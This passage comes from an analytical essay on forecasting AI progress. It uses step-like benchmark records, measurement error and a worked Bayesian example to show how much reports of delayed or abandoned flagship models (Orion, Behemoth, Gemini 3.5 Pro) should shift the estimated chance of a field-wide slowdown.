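A record rises in steps, so its growth over a short period depends heavily on which releases fall within that period. In the 17 six-month windows that start on the first of each month from October 2024 to February 2026, the record rose by between 3.2 and 11.4 points, with an average of 7.4. The slowest window began in May 2025 and the fastest in November 2025, but it is implausible that the pace of progress more than tripled between them. The windows also overlap so much that they contain fewer than four separate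 half-years.

In an earlier and more extreme case, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, so a window starting in June 2023, for example, would show no progress. The record began its fastest climb soon afterward.

Measurement error adds to the problem. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, and the one for GPT-5 Pro runs from 148.9 to 152.5. At the ends of those intervals, the rise over the Behemoth window could be as small as 0.4 points or as large as 7.1, though either extreme is unlikely. Scores also shift by about a point between editions. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166, while another Epoch AI page gives 167.

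A general index also may not measure the ability a report is about. Astra led the general index in September, but Lee notes that it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 3 points on the software engineering version. A leak about weak coding could therefore be right even while the general record kept rising. Complaints about everyday usefulness could be right too. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

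The Orion report was about pretraining, and GPT-4.5 did surprisingly well by the standard of earlier chat models. On the index, it scored 2 points above Epoch AI's slower trend line for non-reasoning models, about four months ahead of that trend, but 6 points below the line for reasoning models. It looked bad next to o1 and fell short of the hopes of people who remembered the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

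### A worked update

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a report should change a forecast. The inputs below are all invented for illustration. Let "slowdown" mean that the record rises at half its usual rate over the coming year, and suppose a forecaster gives that a 15 percent chance before reading the report.

The likelihood ratio depends on how often bad reports appear when nothing is wrong with the field. Suppose a quarter of large projects disappoint their companies in normal times, 40 percent would do so in a slowdown, and half of all disappointments reach the press. A given project then has a 12.5 percent chance of a bad report in normal times and a 20 percent chance in a slowdown. The report is therefore 1.6 times as likely in a slowdown as in normal times (20 ÷ 12.5).

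The rule works with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 15 percent chance of a slowdown is odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176. Multiplying those odds by 1.6 gives 0.282, which converts back to a probability of 0.282 ÷ 1.282, or 22 percent. One report has therefore raised the chance of a slowdown by 7 percentage points.

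Three independent reports each multiply the odds by 1.6, or about 4.1 in all, and raise the chance to 42 percent. But reports are seldom independent. If the second and third come largely from people who had already talked to the first reporter, those two might each multiply the odds by only 1.1, and all three together would raise the chance to 25 percent.

The reports of November 2024 were only partly independent of one another. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* took a series of articles in one week as fresh support for the idea that scaling was running out. Bloomberg's article that month added new claims about Anthropic and Google but also covered OpenAI, so a reader who counted it as wholly separate from The Information's report would have counted Orion twice. Heise's *The end of scaling* treated Orion and the missing Claude 3.5 Opus as signs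 of the same trouble. Six months later, the Wall Street Journal's subheading on Behemoth, as quoted by Parekh in *AI*, said that Meta's struggle "mirrors issues at some top AI companies", which gave readers context but was not a new finding about those companies.

When other outlets simply repeat a report, as they did with Bloomberg's July 2026 report on Gemini 3.5 Pro, they add even less evidence. Axios did its own interviews at Google a week later, which adds more, although Bloomberg may have spoken to some of the same people.

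The ratio of 1.6 also applies only if the forecaster picked the project before seeing any news about it. Most people notice whichever project has gone wrong. If ten large projects are under way, the chance of a bad report about at least one of them is 74 percent in normal times and 89 percent in a slowdown. That ratio is only 1.2, so learning that "another AI company is in trouble" raises the chance of a slowdown from 15 to 18 percent.

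Later releases are also evidence of whether progress has slowed. The record rose by at least 5 points in 14 of the 17 six-month windows above, which suggests that a rise of that size has about an 80 percent chance in normal times. If we assume a 30 percent chance in a slowdown, such a rise multiplies the odds of a slowdown by 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 0.375. The table shows the result for each starting point.

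| Evidence | Chance of a slowdown | After the record rises by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 15% | 6% |
| A report about some project among ten | 18% | 7% |
| One report about a project chosen beforehand | 22% | 10% |
| Three reports with shared sources | 25% | 11% |
| Three independent reports | 42% | 21% |

One strong half-year more than cancels the effect of one report of a failed project. Even after three independent reports, it leaves the forecast only a little above the original 15 percent. Forecasts should have changed in roughly this way after Orion, when the record rose by 10.4 points.

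If the record rises by less than 5 points, the odds go up instead, by a factor of 0.70 ÷ 0.20, or 3.5. A forecaster who had moved to 22 percent after the Behemoth report would have reached 50 percent on November 15, 2025. Three days later, after Gemini 3 Pro came out, the same calculation would have given 10 percent. A forecast should not change that much because of where the window ends. Averaging over several end dates, or allowing for a flagship model known to be nearly ready, would avoid most of the swing.

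A release by another company can reverse a forecast about the field but not one about the company in the report. Fable 5.2 was strong evidence against a general slowdown, but only Google's own releases could show whether Google had fixed its coding problem. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days that month. Reports since July had described a delay or cancellation at each company. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after cancelling 6.1. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI made that measurement itself, but the result still makes a serious loss of ability at the company unlikely.

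### What leaks and release records leave out

An employee pleased with a model has little reason to risk their job by telling a reporter, and a training run going to plan isn't much of a story. People who are leaving, or who lost an argument about the design, have more reason to talk. A reporter can also easily find ten unhappy people in a company as large as Google, even when most of their colleagues are content.

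This bias matters less if the forecaster allows for it. In the worked example, half of all disappointments reached the press. If three-quarters had, the chances of a bad report about a given project would have been 18.75 and 30 percent, and the ratio would still be 1.6. Forecasters go wrong when they count bad reports without asking how many would have appeared anyway. They can also go wrong when the share of disappointments that leak changes. After one big story about AI hitting a wall, editors want more such stories, so the number of reports may rise even if disappointments have not become more common.

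Large construction and software projects commonly finish late, and AI developers also missed most of the promised dates for models discussed earlier. A report that a model is behind schedule, with no further detail, is therefore almost as likely when AI development is going well as when it is going badly, so it should change a forecast little.

Companies, by contrast, tend to describe their own projects favorably. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (2026), Google said on stage in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro was "showing great improvements". It would probably have said the same about almost any model it planned to sell. Companies also choose which dates to announce. Google looks less reliable than Meta partly because it named a month for its flagship, while Meta never publicly committed to a date for Behemoth.

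Some failures probably leave no trace. In November 2024 an article in the newsletter Understanding AI described two large models as still to come, Claude 3.5 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Ultra. The absence of Claude 3.5 Opus became well known. Gemini 1.5 Ultra is also missing from Epoch AI's table, and outsiders don't know whether Google trained the model and dropped it or never started.

Medical researchers have faced the same difficulty with drug trials. Companies used to publish the successful trials and not the others, so even doctors who read every published paper overestimated how well the drugs worked. Many countries now require a company to register a trial before it begins, which lets outsiders count the trials that never led to a paper. Outsiders can't do the same for training runs, because AI companies keep no public register of them.

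The failure rate is mostly guesswork, because outsiders don't know how many projects companies have abandoned in secret. Segreto counted 67 flagship releases up to mid-2026. By then, outsiders knew of three large models that companies had apparently abandoned, Arrakis, Claude 3.5 Opus and Behemoth. If those were the only failures, the rate would be 3 in 70, or 4 percent. If companies had secretly abandoned five more for each of these, it would be 18 in 85, or 21 percent, which also fits the public evidence.

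The index has the same gap, because Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and a model that nobody outside the developer can use will rarely have them. Behemoth and 3.5 Opus therefore have no score. A failed model would not have changed the record anyway, since the record changes only when a model beats it. GPT-4.5 never held the record, so a chart of record holders would look the same if OpenAI had not built it.

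Whether failed projects matter depends on the forecast. A forecaster predicting the best model a customer can buy needs to consider only released models, since customers can't buy the others. Predicting whether a particular project will succeed also requires data on failures, and a forecaster who looks only at releases will be too optimistic. Relying on news stories for both questions tends to make a forecaster too pessimistic about the field.

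### What makes a report informative

A comparison with a named model is more useful than any adjective, because readers can check it later. The leak that placed Meta's Avocado between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.0 held up well. Muse Spark, probably the same model, scores 152.6 in Epoch AI's table, between 145.8 for the best version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap to Gemini 3 Pro is too small to mean much, and Meta had four more weeks to improve the model. The Behemoth leak was vaguer, and its wording changed as others repeated it. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* called the delay indefinite in its opening sentence and gave "fall or later" in the next paragraph.

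The number of sources behind each claim also matters, because one article can contain both strong and weak claims. Bloomberg had ten sources on Google's delay but only one on the new training data. 9to5Google inferred from the training data claim alone that development had gone through some kind of reset.

It helps if separate reports had already pointed to the same cause before anything visibly went wrong. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) appeared on April 21, four weeks before Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June. It cited current and former employees and executives who were worried about the company's position in AI coding. Shao cites another report that by April Google had set up a coding "strike team" that included its cofounder Sergey Brin. Neither report predicted a delay, but they gave a reason to doubt the June date while traders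 put the chance of a release by the end of June at 87 percent.

A company's response to a report can be evidence of whether the report is accurate if the company sometimes denies reports. Google called a later report about Gemini 4 inaccurate, so the fact that it didn't dispute the delay of 3.5 Pro was a small sign that the report was right. A statement a company makes against its own interest, such as Anthropic's warning to investors that it had postponed a training run, deserves more trust.

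How much a reported setback should change a forecast of the whole field depends mostly on whether competitors are likely to have the same problem. A report that employees are disappointed with a company's new model might multiply the odds of a slowdown by 1.1, raising a 15 percent chance to 16 percent. Suppose the report instead says that the finished model, after post-training, was no better than one released a year earlier, and that engineers at two rival companies had separately run into the same shortage of data. Multiplying the odds by 3 would then be reasonable, which would raise the chance from 15 to 35 percent.
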